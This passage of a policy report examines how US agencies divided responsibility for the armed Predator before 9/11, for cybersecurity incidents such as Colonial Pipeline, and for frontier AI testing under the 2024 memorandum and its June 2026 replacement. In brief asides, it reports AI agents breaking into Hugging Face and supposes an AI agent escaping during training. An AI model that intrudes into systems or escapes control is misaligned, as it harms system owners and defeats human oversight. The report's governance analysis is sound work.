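Judged by the six elements, no agency owned the armed Predator. The Air Force had the aircraft and the engineers, while the CIA had much of the information and a legal opinion that it could fire. Neither had a clear mandate or an agreed budget, and nobody had agreed to be accountable for a mistake. On September 10, Hadley asked Tenet to draft new legal authority for the CIA to use lethal force.

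### How well the theories did

Wilson's theory fits this case best. The armed Predator was a joint venture with a rival, it revived the CIA's worst institutional memory, and the head of the agency resisted it while some of his subordinates were eager. That split is harder to explain with Allison's model if the model assumes that everyone in an agency takes the same side. But the cautious language agreed on September 4 does look like the kind of bargain Allison described.

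The evidence for Halperin's view is mixed. When Clarke proposed a center at the Treasury to analyze terrorist financing, neither the Treasury nor the CIA would commit resources to it. The Treasury regulators were busy with drug money and fraud, and the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit thought that tracking money revealed little about terrorists' plans. Halperin would expect both reactions to work outside an organization's essence. But the Air Force moved quickly to arm an unmanned plane, which he would expect a service devoted to pilots to delay. General John Jumper, who had seen Predators used in the Balkans, started the program to arm them. He told the 9/11 Commission that he would be shocked to find anything since the 1980s that had moved faster. He was describing his own program, but the Commission also called the pace extraordinary.

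Clarke's difficulties fit Zegart's view that departments defend themselves against central control. He could call meetings and write angry memos, but he could not order the CIA to spend money. Yet Hadley, who spoke for the national security staff that Zegart considers a success, could not settle the dispute either.

Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, the CIA was directing armed Predators over Afghanistan, and it later ran a long campaign of drone strikes. The agency's essence (its idea of itself) and its founding law could hardly have changed in that time, but the president had given it broad authority to kill, and doing nothing had become much more dangerous for an official than making a mistake. This is good evidence that blame and legal authority mattered more in 2001 than the agency's essence.

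The Commission found that these debates did little to advance or delay the armed Predator, because the main obstacles were technical, so it would be wrong to blame them for bin Laden's survival. The Hellfire missile had been built to hit tanks, and in the planned configuration it could not hit a moving vehicle. The dispute over risk probably did keep the unarmed flights, which had found the man in white, from resuming that summer. Tenet's questions were still good ones, because a government should know who may order a killing before it sends the aircraft.

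### When overlap protects

If agencies avoid dangerous work, one remedy is to give the same work to several of them. Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) made the classic case for this. It begins with an airliner that landed safely after its rudder failed, because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the plane. Commercial airliners are reliable because they are very redundant, and Landau thought government should be redundant too. He warned that in an organization with the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

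If one inspector misses 10 percent of bombs, adding a second who is equally good and works independently reduces the share that gets past both to 1 percent.

Something like this happened in December 1999, when Ahmed Ressam was driving explosives from Canada toward Los Angeles airport. Immigration agents in Victoria, British Columbia, checked his passport against their databases, glanced at the car and let him board the ferry. On the American side, customs officers noticed that he was nervous and searched the trunk. The two agencies used different methods, and the customs officers didn't need anyone's permission to stop him.

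But suppose each inspector relaxes because the other is there, and now misses 40 percent. Together they miss 16 percent, which is worse than one careful inspector. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticized earlier work for ignoring such behavior. In his model, extra agencies help most when none of them shares the goals of the politician who assigns the task. If even one does, the temptation to leave the work to others can make several agencies less effective than one.

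The hunt for al Qaeda included at least two failures of this sort. In January 2000 the CIA was tracking suspected terrorists in Malaysia, and the FBI noted that the CIA had the lead and would tell it if a domestic angle arose. In March the CIA learned that one of the men, Nawaf al Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't tell the FBI or anyone else outside its Counterterrorist Center, and Hazmi later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. After al Qaeda bombed the destroyer *USS Cole* in October 2000, President Clinton waited for the CIA or the FBI to tell him definitively who was responsible. Tenet was surprised to learn this afterward. He thought he had presented the evidence and the White House had to decide whether it was enough.

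The armed Predator had a different problem, because it had no redundancy. The Air Force had the planes, the CIA was the proposed operator, and the White House had to approve, so a refusal by any of them could stop the flight. If two agencies must both agree, and each independently agrees nine times out of ten, the flight goes ahead only 81 percent of the time. Calling every shared task "redundant" hides the differences between such arrangements. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) separates this one, which gives each agency a veto, from true overlap, in which two agencies have essentially the same function. It also describes agencies with related pieces of one job, such as the roughly 15 that deal with food safety, and agencies with different missions that must cooperate on a particular task.

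Overlapping responsibility therefore protects against a danger when each agency can detect it and stop it alone, and is accountable for its own check regardless of what the others do. It gives an agency an excuse not to act when the agency needs the others' consent, or can plausibly say it thought they were handling the problem.

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies would solve the problem. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed parts of more than 40 agencies after 2001, and disputes over jurisdiction continued. They prefer tools that make separate agencies work together. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended several of these, including joint rules and written agreements. Some of the tools are strong, such as the Endangered Species Act's requirement that agencies consult wildlife officials before major actions, where ignoring the advice can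 bring penalties. But when Hadley asked for an agreement between the CIA and the Pentagon in July 2001, he didn't get one by his deadline. Agencies that coordinate this way still need someone with the power to settle their disputes, and Freeman and Rossi look mainly to the president for that.

### A prediction for frontier AI

The theories mostly lead to the same predictions about frontier AI. One is that agencies will compete to test models' cyber capabilities. The NSA would want this task because breaking into networks and protecting them is its central work, the tests yield information it wants anyway, and a discovered flaw is a success it can show to the president. Another prediction is that agencies, above all the Defense Department, will be keen to adopt models, because adoption brings money and serves their existing missions.

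Agencies will probably avoid responsibility for preventing loss of control of AI. Preventing it is not the essence of any large agency. Success would go unnoticed because it would consist of accidents that didn't happen, while a failure could end careers. The agency in charge would also depend on companies for access and on other departments for expertise, the kind of joint venture Wilson advised executives to distrust. Agencies are therefore likely to claim the part of the problem that looks like hacking, and to offer guidance or coordination on the rest without asking for the power to stop a developer.

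CAISSI could be an exception, because a small testing center with few established missions has more reason than the NSA to claim a task that nobody else wants. Zegart, however, would expect larger departments to keep the center weak.

Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, as the theories would suggest, but it is weak evidence because it was public before this report made the prediction. An agency's own requests for money and legal powers would be better evidence. The prediction would be wrong if a major department asked Congress for the duty to prevent loss of control, with its own staff and budget, before a serious accident forced it to. The CIA's change of course in 2001 suggests that agencies might start to compete for the task after an accident, as long as doing nothing had come to draw more blame than trying and failing.

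## How the United States divided responsibility for cybersecurity

Private companies own most of the computer networks that Americans depend on, just as they own the leading AI models. A hospital or a power company buys its own computers and decides how well to protect them. If a criminal gang or a foreign spy service breaks in, the damage can reach people who have never dealt with the company.

In 1997 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added information security to its list of high-risk areas. GAO's *Clarity of Leadership Urgently Needed to Fully Implement the National Strategy* (2020) identified 23 federal bodies with a role in the nation's cybersecurity.

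### Who defends which network

Most of these bodies got their cybersecurity role because of work they already did. The FBI investigates computer break-ins because they are crimes and often espionage. The Defense Department protects the military's networks, and the NSA sets security rules for classified systems across the government. Homeland Security works mainly through CISA, a directorate that Congress renamed in 2018. Other departments became "sector agencies" for the industries they knew.

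| Network | Main federal body | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal agencies | CISA | Compliance with binding directives |
| Military networks | Defense | Obedience to orders |
| Classified systems | NSA | Compliance with binding directives, since 2022 |
| Defense contractors | Defense | Security and incident reports, through contract clauses |
| Hospitals and health insurers | Health and Human Services | Compliance with patient-data rules, backed by fines |
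| Water systems | Environmental Protection Agency | Very little, since it mostly offers guidance and training |
| Oil and gas pipelines | Transportation Security Administration, with Energy | Compliance with security directives, since 2021 |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order the Department of Agriculture to fix a flaw in its software but can only advise a city waterworks to do so. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency required states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Several states and two water industry associations sued, a federal appeals court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October.

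For most industries the government relied on a voluntary framework of good practices from NIST. In February 2020 GAO reported that most of the nine sector agencies had no method for finding out how far companies in their industries had adopted it.

### The 2016 directive, step by step

The government settled who responds to a cyberattack much more clearly than who prevents one. In July 2016, President Obama signed *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, known as PPD-41. MeriTalk reported that his homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question she heard too often from companies and citizens: "who do I call for help?"

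The first step is to decide how serious an incident is. Under PPD-41, a cyber incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Officials grade incidents from 0 to 5. Anything at level 3 or above counts as significant and triggers the directive's coordination rules, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016). Defense Daily's *Cyber Incident Schema* describes level 4 as likely to have a significant impact on lives or national security, among other things, and level 5 as an imminent threat to lives, the national government, or wide-scale infrastructure services.

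The second step is to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body for the responding agencies and, where useful, private companies. The cabinet-level national security committee, its deputies, and a standing White House committee called the Cyber Response Group can each order one. Any two agencies that usually sit on the Cyber Response Group can also request one. The government must form a group if a significant incident hits a company where Homeland Security has determined that an attack could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

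Within the group, three agencies lead.

- The FBI leads *threat response*. It collects evidence, identifies the attacker, looks for other victims and finds ways to disrupt the attack.
- Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads *asset response*. It helps victims close the hole and recover, and warns others with the same weakness.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads *intelligence support*. It pulls together what the agencies know about the threat and identifies what they don't.

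An official message that Government Technology reprinted compared a cyber incident to arson, with asset responders as the firefighters and threat responders as the detectives. The detectives may want to preserve the scene while the firefighters are putting out the fire. A private victim still manages its own business during the crisis, normally without government involvement.

PPD-41 left every agency with its existing powers and control of its own people and equipment. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) sends disputes to the Cyber Response Group and then, if necessary, to the Deputies Committee. After a coordination group dissolves, the chair of the Cyber Response Group must order a review of how it performed.

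The arrangement has lasted. In December 2020 the security company FireEye found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. The code gave the Russians access to about nine federal agencies. The White House formed a coordination group, and the three lead agencies took their assigned roles with help from the NSA. CISA's draft update of the national response plan (2025) kept both the response group and the coordination group.

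### Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. Colonial carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast. A criminal group called DarkSide had broken into its network through an old remote-access account that required only a password. The group had stolen data and encrypted some business computers. Colonial feared the attackers might reach the equipment that ran the pipeline, so it shut the whole line down.

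Colonial called the FBI that morning, and the FBI told CISA, as PPD-41 requires of the first agency to hear about an incident. The incident easily met the definition of "significant", since drivers were soon emptying gas stations across the Southeast. The White House convened the agencies and put the Energy Department in charge of the overall federal response because the main danger to the public was a fuel shortage.

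Threat response went well. The FBI publicly named DarkSide within three days, and in June the Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom, which was worth about $4.4 million when Colonial paid it. On the intelligence side, President Biden said on May 10 that there was no evidence so far that the Russian government was involved, though there was evidence that the attackers were in Russia.

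Asset response went less well. Colonial had hired a private security firm and had not itself contacted CISA. Four days after the attack, CISA's acting director told a Senate committee that his agency was still waiting for technical details it could use to protect other companies. CISA was the lead agency for asset response, but it had no power to make Colonial share what it knew. Colonial restarted the pipeline on May 12.

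PPD-41 did not make any agency responsible for preventing the attack. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, had been responsible for pipeline security since soon after the September 11 attacks, but it relied on voluntary guidelines. In 2018, GAO found that staffing in the TSA's pipeline branch had ranged from one to 14 employees since 2010, for 2.7 million miles of pipeline nationwide. Colonial had postponed a voluntary TSA review of its security.

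Three weeks after the attack, the TSA ordered pipeline companies to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours. In July it ordered them to adopt specific protections. Neither order required a new law, because the TSA had held the mandate and the legal authority for almost 20 years. It had not used them this way before, and it had few people who could have written a good rule.

### A director who cannot give orders

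Congress had created the post of National Cyber Director four months before Colonial shut down, but nobody had filled it yet.

Commissions began asking for a White House office for cyberspace in 2008, when a panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed one. President Obama appointed a cybersecurity coordinator in December 2009. Presidential Policy Directive 41 later made the coordinator chair of the Cyber Response Group. In May 2018 the first Trump administration abolished the post and passed its duties to a senior director on the National Security Council staff.

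In 2020 GAO examined the administration's plan for carrying out its cyber strategy. The plan listed 191 activities and named an agency to lead each. But it gave no goals or timelines for 46 of them and did not identify the resources needed for 160. The council's staff told GAO that they checked in with the agencies periodically and that each agency was responsible for determining the status of its own activities. GAO concluded that it was unclear which official would hold an agency accountable.

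The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts that Congress set up, had made a similar complaint in March 2020, finding "no single voice charged and empowered" to align the agencies' policies and budgets. The commission proposed a Senate-confirmed director with about 50 staff, who would not run any agency's daily operations but would have strong influence over their cyber budgets. Agencies would send these budgets to the director before the White House budget office saw them, and would have to make the director's changes or explain why they couldn't. The budget office would need the director's agreement for any significant change of its own.

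Congress created the position of director but did not adopt that budget process. The section of the U.S. Code titled *National Cyber Director* makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. The director coordinates the national strategy and the planning for major attacks, and may hire up to 75 people outside the usual civil service rules. The director also reviews agencies' budget proposals and advises agency heads on whether the proposals fit the strategy. The law leaves every agency head's authority unchanged and gives the director no power to direct criminal investigations, military operations, intelligence work or diplomacy.

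GAO asked for a leader with authority "over budgets and resources" and later marked the request as implemented, which seems generous. DeBacker (2021) concluded in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* that the director has no significant legal authority apart from the president's and cannot force an agency to revise its budget. But he thought the director had an advantage over earlier coordinators because Senate confirmation lets the president delegate presidential powers to the office, perhaps including emergency economic powers to make companies report foreign cyberattacks.

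DeBacker also pointed out that the director would be harder to hold accountable, because the executive branch would treat the director as a close presidential adviser, resist some inquiries from Congress, and exempt the office from public records requests. Congress created a more permanent coordinator, but may find it harder to question the director than the head of an ordinary agency. Congress also declined to reorganize its committees. The Solarium Commission had wanted each chamber to create a single select committee on cybersecurity, and neither did.

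The advisory role has still had some value. Since 2022 the director has issued joint guidance with the budget office on agencies' cyber spending, and the office's plan for the 2023 strategy included the milestones that GAO had found missing from the earlier one. But a role that relies on influence depends heavily on who holds it. The first director resigned in February 2023, and GAO (2023) reported that an acting official was still doing the job in July.

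### A reporting law that is still waiting for its rule

The SolarWinds and Colonial attacks also convinced Congress that the government couldn't keep relying on victims to volunteer information. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links both attacks to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, which became law in March 2022. The act requires infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

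These duties begin only when CISA's rule takes effect. The version the agency proposed in April 2024 would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors. Companies in those sectors that exceed the government's size limit for a small business would generally have to report, as would some smaller ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026), the largest group is 72,000 defense contractors, who already report incidents to the Defense Department.

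Many companies objected to the proposed rule. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* describes comments that asked CISA to narrow the rule, clarify its terms and fit it better with other agencies' requirements. The proposal would already excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it reports to another agency that has an agreement to share its reports with CISA. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

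CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own targets of May and September 2026. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House budget office on October 1 for the last major review before publication. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, almost six years after the Colonial attack. A company in Colonial's position would then have to tell CISA what had happened. If it stayed silent, CISA could subpoena it, and the government could go to court to enforce the subpoena.

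### What CISA lost in 2025 and 2026

CISA will have to read those reports with far fewer people than it had when it proposed the rule. It had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 by early 2026, after layoffs, buyouts and transfers. Homeland Security planned to keep only 889 CISA employees at work during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025. Another lapse in the department's funding the following spring delayed CISA's meetings with companies about the reporting rule.

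For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut about $495 million from CISA's budget of nearly $3 billion and to eliminate more than 1,000 positions. House appropriators proposed cutting about $135 million instead. In its next request, the administration sought a cut of roughly $700 million. Officials said CISA had strayed into policing online speech and that they were returning it to its core mission. But work on disinformation had never taken much of the agency's budget, so ending it could not account for cuts this large.

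The government also lost a way to learn from failures. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that studied major cyberattacks. At the time, the board was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

CISA was short of resources even before it lost staff. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission calculated that nearly 60 percent of the agency's budget went to protecting federal networks and only 15 percent to supporting the private sector. Executive Order 14409 gave CISA new work on AI in June 2026, after the staff losses.

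### Why response worked better than prevention

Nineteen years passed between GAO's first high-risk listing and PPD-41, and another four and a half before the United States created the National Cyber Director. General incident reporting will have taken about 30 years from that first listing to come into force. The resulting division of responsibility works reasonably well once an attack has happened. The lead agencies have different skills and can mostly work at the same time, so they don't have to settle who is in charge before acting. If a victim calls the wrong agency, the report still reaches the right one.

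Prevention has no comparable arrangement. In December 2020, the month FireEye exposed the SolarWinds operation, GAO reported that none of 23 agencies had fully adopted the basic practices for managing risks from their technology suppliers. GAO's *Federal Government Needs to Urgently Pursue Critical Actions* repeated the finding in 2021, although it called the new director's post an essential step. The government can command federal agencies, but its power to require protection in private industry varies by sector, and officials often began using that power only after a disaster.

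There are serious arguments for this division. Each company knows its own systems best, and detailed federal rules can reduce security to filling in forms. No agency could carefully inspect 316,000 organizations. A government that can't prevent most break-ins may do better to focus on fast recovery and warning the next victim.

This defense is much weaker for frontier AI because so few companies develop it. An agency could station experts at each American developer, read every incident report and know the safety managers by name. Congress could write a reporting law for these companies without the long argument over scope that slowed CIRCIA. Fixing a flaw in a model before release also protects everyone who uses it, whereas fixing one hospital's password policy protects only that hospital.

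The advantage of having few developers shrinks once one of them publishes a model's weights, because thousands of people may then run and modify the model, and defending against its misuse becomes an ordinary cybersecurity problem. Having few developers also makes the government dependent on them, since an agency that needs their cooperation to get any information will hesitate to anger even one.

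PPD-41 is also a poor fit for some AI dangers. Its severity scale grades threats to computers and the things computers control. Like the October 2026 practices, it may not cover a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen. If an AI agent escapes during training, the FBI may find no criminal to pursue, and the company that needs help may also have caused the harm. No equivalent directive for AI existed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

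The small number of frontier AI developers would help most with staffing. The TSA's pipeline branch had six employees in 2018, or one for every 450,000 miles of pipeline. Six people would also be too few to oversee frontier AI, but that would be about one for each leading American developer.

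## What the 2024 National Security Memorandum assigned to each agency

The memorandum that President Biden signed on October 24, 2024 was the closest the United States came to a directive like PPD-41 for frontier AI. It divided the testing of models among Commerce, the NSA, Energy and Homeland Security. President Trump rescinded it five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Why the White House wrote it

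Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the memorandum, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The order also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and directed NIST to write testing guidelines. But those guidelines did not cover national security systems, the computer systems that the military and intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive work.

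The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) also introduced the legal term "dual-use foundation model", which the memorandum reused. It means a very large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such use.

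Jake Sullivan, then the National Security Advisor, gave three reasons why AI was hard for the government to handle in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). It was advancing faster than earlier technologies. Experts disagreed so much about what came next that policy had to work whether progress sped up or stalled. And private companies were leading its development, whereas public money had driven much of the early work on nuclear physics, space and the internet. He also worried that American agencies would be slower than China's to use AI, even if American companies built the best models. Much of the memorandum is therefore about buying AI and hiring people who understand it.

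The memorandum was meant mainly to set commitments for the government rather than rules for companies. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' voluntary safety promises binding. An official replied that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum's emphasis was on "making commitments ourselves as a government".

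### Who got which task

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set most deadlines as a number of days after signing. The table converts them to dates.

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through its AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Be the primary contact for developers and lead voluntary unclassified testing | Tests of at least two unreleased models by April 22, 2025 | Cyber, biological, chemical, and models acting on their own |
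| Commerce, through AISI | Issue guidance on testing models and managing their risks | April 22, 2025 | Mainly misuse |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop rapid classified tests | February 21, 2025 | Cyberattack |
| Energy, mainly through its nuclear security agency | Seek to develop rapid tests, then evaluate a first model | February 21 and April 22, 2025 | Nuclear and radiological |
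| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI together | Write a roadmap for classified tests | May 22, 2025 | Chemical and biological |
| Energy | Start a pilot project with facilities for classified tests | July 21, 2025 | Chemical and biological |
| Homeland Security | Supply threat information and help interpret results | Ongoing | Chemical and biological |
| Director of National Intelligence, with other agencies | List the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could attack | April 22, 2025 | Disruption and compromise by foreign actors |
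| National Security Advisor | Pass the agencies' reports to the president and convene them to align their rules | First reports by July 21, 2025 | All of the above |

The memorandum divided testing among agencies by classification and subject. AISI led unclassified tests of everything except nuclear risk, and agencies with classified knowledge ran the classified tests. Any agency that tested a model for safety had to share its results with AISI within 30 days, as far as classification allowed. This division was sensible because a tester can check whether a model finds flaws in ordinary software without classified information, but needs it to compare the model with a foreign spy service's hacking tools.

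The memorandum assigned the NSA to develop classified cyber tests and Energy to try to do the same for nuclear risk, but it named no lead agency for chemical and biological risk. It stated only that "the United States Government shall advance classified evaluations". The three agencies' roadmap was due a month after Energy was supposed to have finished its first nuclear evaluation. There was reason for caution, because testing whether a model can help design a pathogen can look like designing one. The roadmap had to consider how to keep other people from mistaking the tests for a weapons program.

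The memorandum assigned testing for loss of control only to AISI, which was to examine whether a model could carry out malicious behavior by itself or automate the development of other dangerous models. No department with a large budget had a similar task, though several were to fund research on AI safety in general.

Biden came much closer to naming risk owners for the government's own use of AI. Each agency that used AI in national security systems was to have a chief AI officer with primary responsibility for managing the risks. A companion framework let that officer waive safety practices in certain cases. CSIS explains that the officer could not delegate this authority and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the National Security Advisor within three days. The Defense Department similarly requires an official who accepts a hazard in a weapon to sign for it. No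 similar requirement applied to commercial models intended for public use.

### A model that helps with a pathogen

Suppose that in April 2025 a developer lets AISI test an unreleased model. A tester pretends to be a student whose virus cultures keep dying. The model finds and corrects the mistake in the procedure, as an experienced virologist might.

AISI could test a model only if its developer cooperated, so a company that expected a bad result could have withheld its model. If the developer did cooperate, AISI's staff could run the unclassified test and ask Homeland Security how close the model's answer came to anything a real attacker would need. Energy's pilot facility for classified biological tests wasn't due until July, so they could not count on it.

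AISI or another agency then had to decide whether the finding was serious. The memorandum's formal trigger for a warning was a determination that the model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly". The White House did not define a threshold or say what should happen if agencies disagreed. Homeland Security, for example, might have thought that the model offered no more help than a good textbook. But any one agency could make the determination, so a skeptical department could not block a warning by itself. Landau recommended this protective kind of overlap.

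AISI would have told the developer and shared the results with the National Security Advisor and, "as appropriate", other agencies. The memorandum set no deadline for this warning. It did not specifically require AISI to inform Congress or the Department of Health and Human Services, which would have to respond to an outbreak. AISI had to give the president a summary in its first annual report, due by July 21, but the model might have been on sale by then.

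AISI could recommend better safeguards or a delay, but the developer decided whether to follow the advice. It could still release the model or publish its weights for anyone to download, and the memorandum gave nobody the power to stop it. A presidential memorandum directs the executive branch, so Congress would have to grant any general power to block the release of a commercial model.

In practice, the government's opinion would have had some influence on developers. The National Security Advisor could have called the developer's chief executive, and agencies could have stopped buying the company's products. If someone later used the model in an attack, a written federal warning would have been damaging evidence in court. Most developers would probably have held the model back. The arrangement was least likely to stop a developer that disputed the finding or expected a rival to release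 a similar model the next week.

The Department of Energy's nuclear role had a somewhat stronger basis in existing law. Its yearly assessment was to recommend any corrective action needed to prevent the disclosure of restricted data. This information is "born secret" under the Atomic Energy Act, a status that knowledge about pathogens does not have, so a model that produced details of a bomb design could raise a question under the Act.

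### A clear division of labor, or a contact without power

Supporters could fairly call the memorandum's division of labor on AI risk the clearest the United States had produced. Before October 2024, a company with an alarming test result had plausible reasons to call NIST, the NSA, Energy or the White House. Officials on the White House press call described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for AISI, which was to be developers' first point of contact. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also described AISI as formally authorized for this role. CSIS called the safety sections the clearest articulation to date of how AI safety relates to national security. CSIS was praising the explanation more than the assignment of tasks, but the assignments were also specific, with named testers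 and dates.

In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, Colin Shea-Blymyer wrote that AISI was short of money and staff, and counted eight tasks due within a year that fell wholly or partly on it. He found its role unclear in relation to "expert agencies" such as the NSA. He also thought a single point of contact might attract complaints from companies whose AI products a government buyer had dropped. The memorandum provided no money and made all its tasks subject to what Congress appropriated.

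The voluntary design had an advantage because companies may show more to a tester who cannot punish them. This helps the government find dangers but not stop them. The critics were therefore right about what would happen after a bad result, even though the supporters were right about who should do the testing.

Answerability was also weak. The reports went to the president through the National Security Advisor, a White House aide who does not need Senate confirmation and rarely testifies to Congress. If a developer had released the pathogen model against advice and someone had used it, Congress could have called the director of AISI to testify, but the director could truthfully have said that the institute had sent its recommendations.

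### What agencies carried out

When Biden signed the memorandum, AISI already had access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements it had announced on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with the UK's AI Safety Institute. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the agreements were not legally binding.

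The two institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. They had tested both models before release, so AISI had completed two pre-release tests well before April. Strictly, only o1 counted toward its target of two models, because Anthropic had released the new Claude two days before Biden signed the memorandum.

On November 20, 2024, AISI announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents it as putting the memorandum's approach into practice, though the memorandum had not ordered a taskforce by that name. AISI chaired the taskforce, and its first members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), Homeland Security (including CISA), the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department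 with ten of its national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest (PNNL, 2024). The members were to develop new tests, jointly assess national security risks, and carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

TRAINS partly closed the gap on biological risk by bringing Energy's laboratories, Homeland Security and government medical researchers into one group that could examine the same result. But AISI could only chair the group's meetings. It could not order the NSA to run a test or pay Energy to run one.

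### What lapsed after January 2025

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. Only two deadlines in the public text fell within that time, one for a working group on buying AI and one for a coordination group of chief AI officers. All the deadlines for testing models came later, under his successor. CSIS had pointed out before the election that a new president would face many of the deadlines, whoever won.

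President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a second order that week as directing senior officials to end the measures his predecessor had adopted to regulate advanced models. Trump did not rescind the memorandum that the 2023 order had produced, so it remained nominally in force for the next 16 months.

Voluntary testing fared better than the paperwork during this period. AISI became CAISI in June 2025 and remained the primary contact, but on a different basis. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the designation to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and does not mention the memorandum. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, renegotiated the 2024 agreements, and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The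 new agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. TRAINS had members from more than ten agencies.

AISI had published a second draft of its guidance on preventing misuse in January 2025, but it did not release a final version by the April deadline. The agencies' annual reports were for the president, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agencies wrote them. At least one report, from the foreign aid agency USAID, probably never arrived, since it was due by July 21, 2025, and the administration ended USAID's work as a separate agency on July 1.

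### The replacement of June 2026

On June 5, 2026, three days after signing Executive Order 14409, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption, but Klare sees the two June directives as more cautious. Both readings are defensible because Small Wars Journal compared the new memorandum with Biden's, while Klare compared the directives with the greater freedom Trump had initially given AI companies.

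The new memorandum mostly concerns AI that the government itself uses. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or alter a system the military depends on. The Defense Department, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI for national security. The methods were to go to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, not the National Security Advisor. Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA were also to help willing companies protect their models from theft.

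The new memorandum gives Commerce no task, and its addressees include neither Commerce nor the Department of Health and Human Services. The public text assigns nobody to test commercial models for nuclear, chemical or biological risks, although a classified annex, due by early September, might. The public text also defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again. The definition covers systems that lose data or stop working properly, so it fits a malfunctioning government system better than a private model that helps someone grow a virus.

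CAISI could still find that model through its voluntary agreements and share the result with the other members of TRAINS. But the president's memorandum no longer includes the 2024 instruction to warn the developer on the government's behalf.

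## What the government can legally require AI developers to tell it

Developers can decline CAISI's tests, but for about a year the government could compel them to provide information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing or planning to develop a dual-use foundation model.

### A survey power from 1950

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the government could direct industry toward military needs. To administer the act, the president can collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony. These powers can be used to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The president has delegated the power to conduct such studies to Commerce, whose Bureau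 of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey important industries. Willfully refusing to answer is a crime, but the maximum fine is only $10,000.

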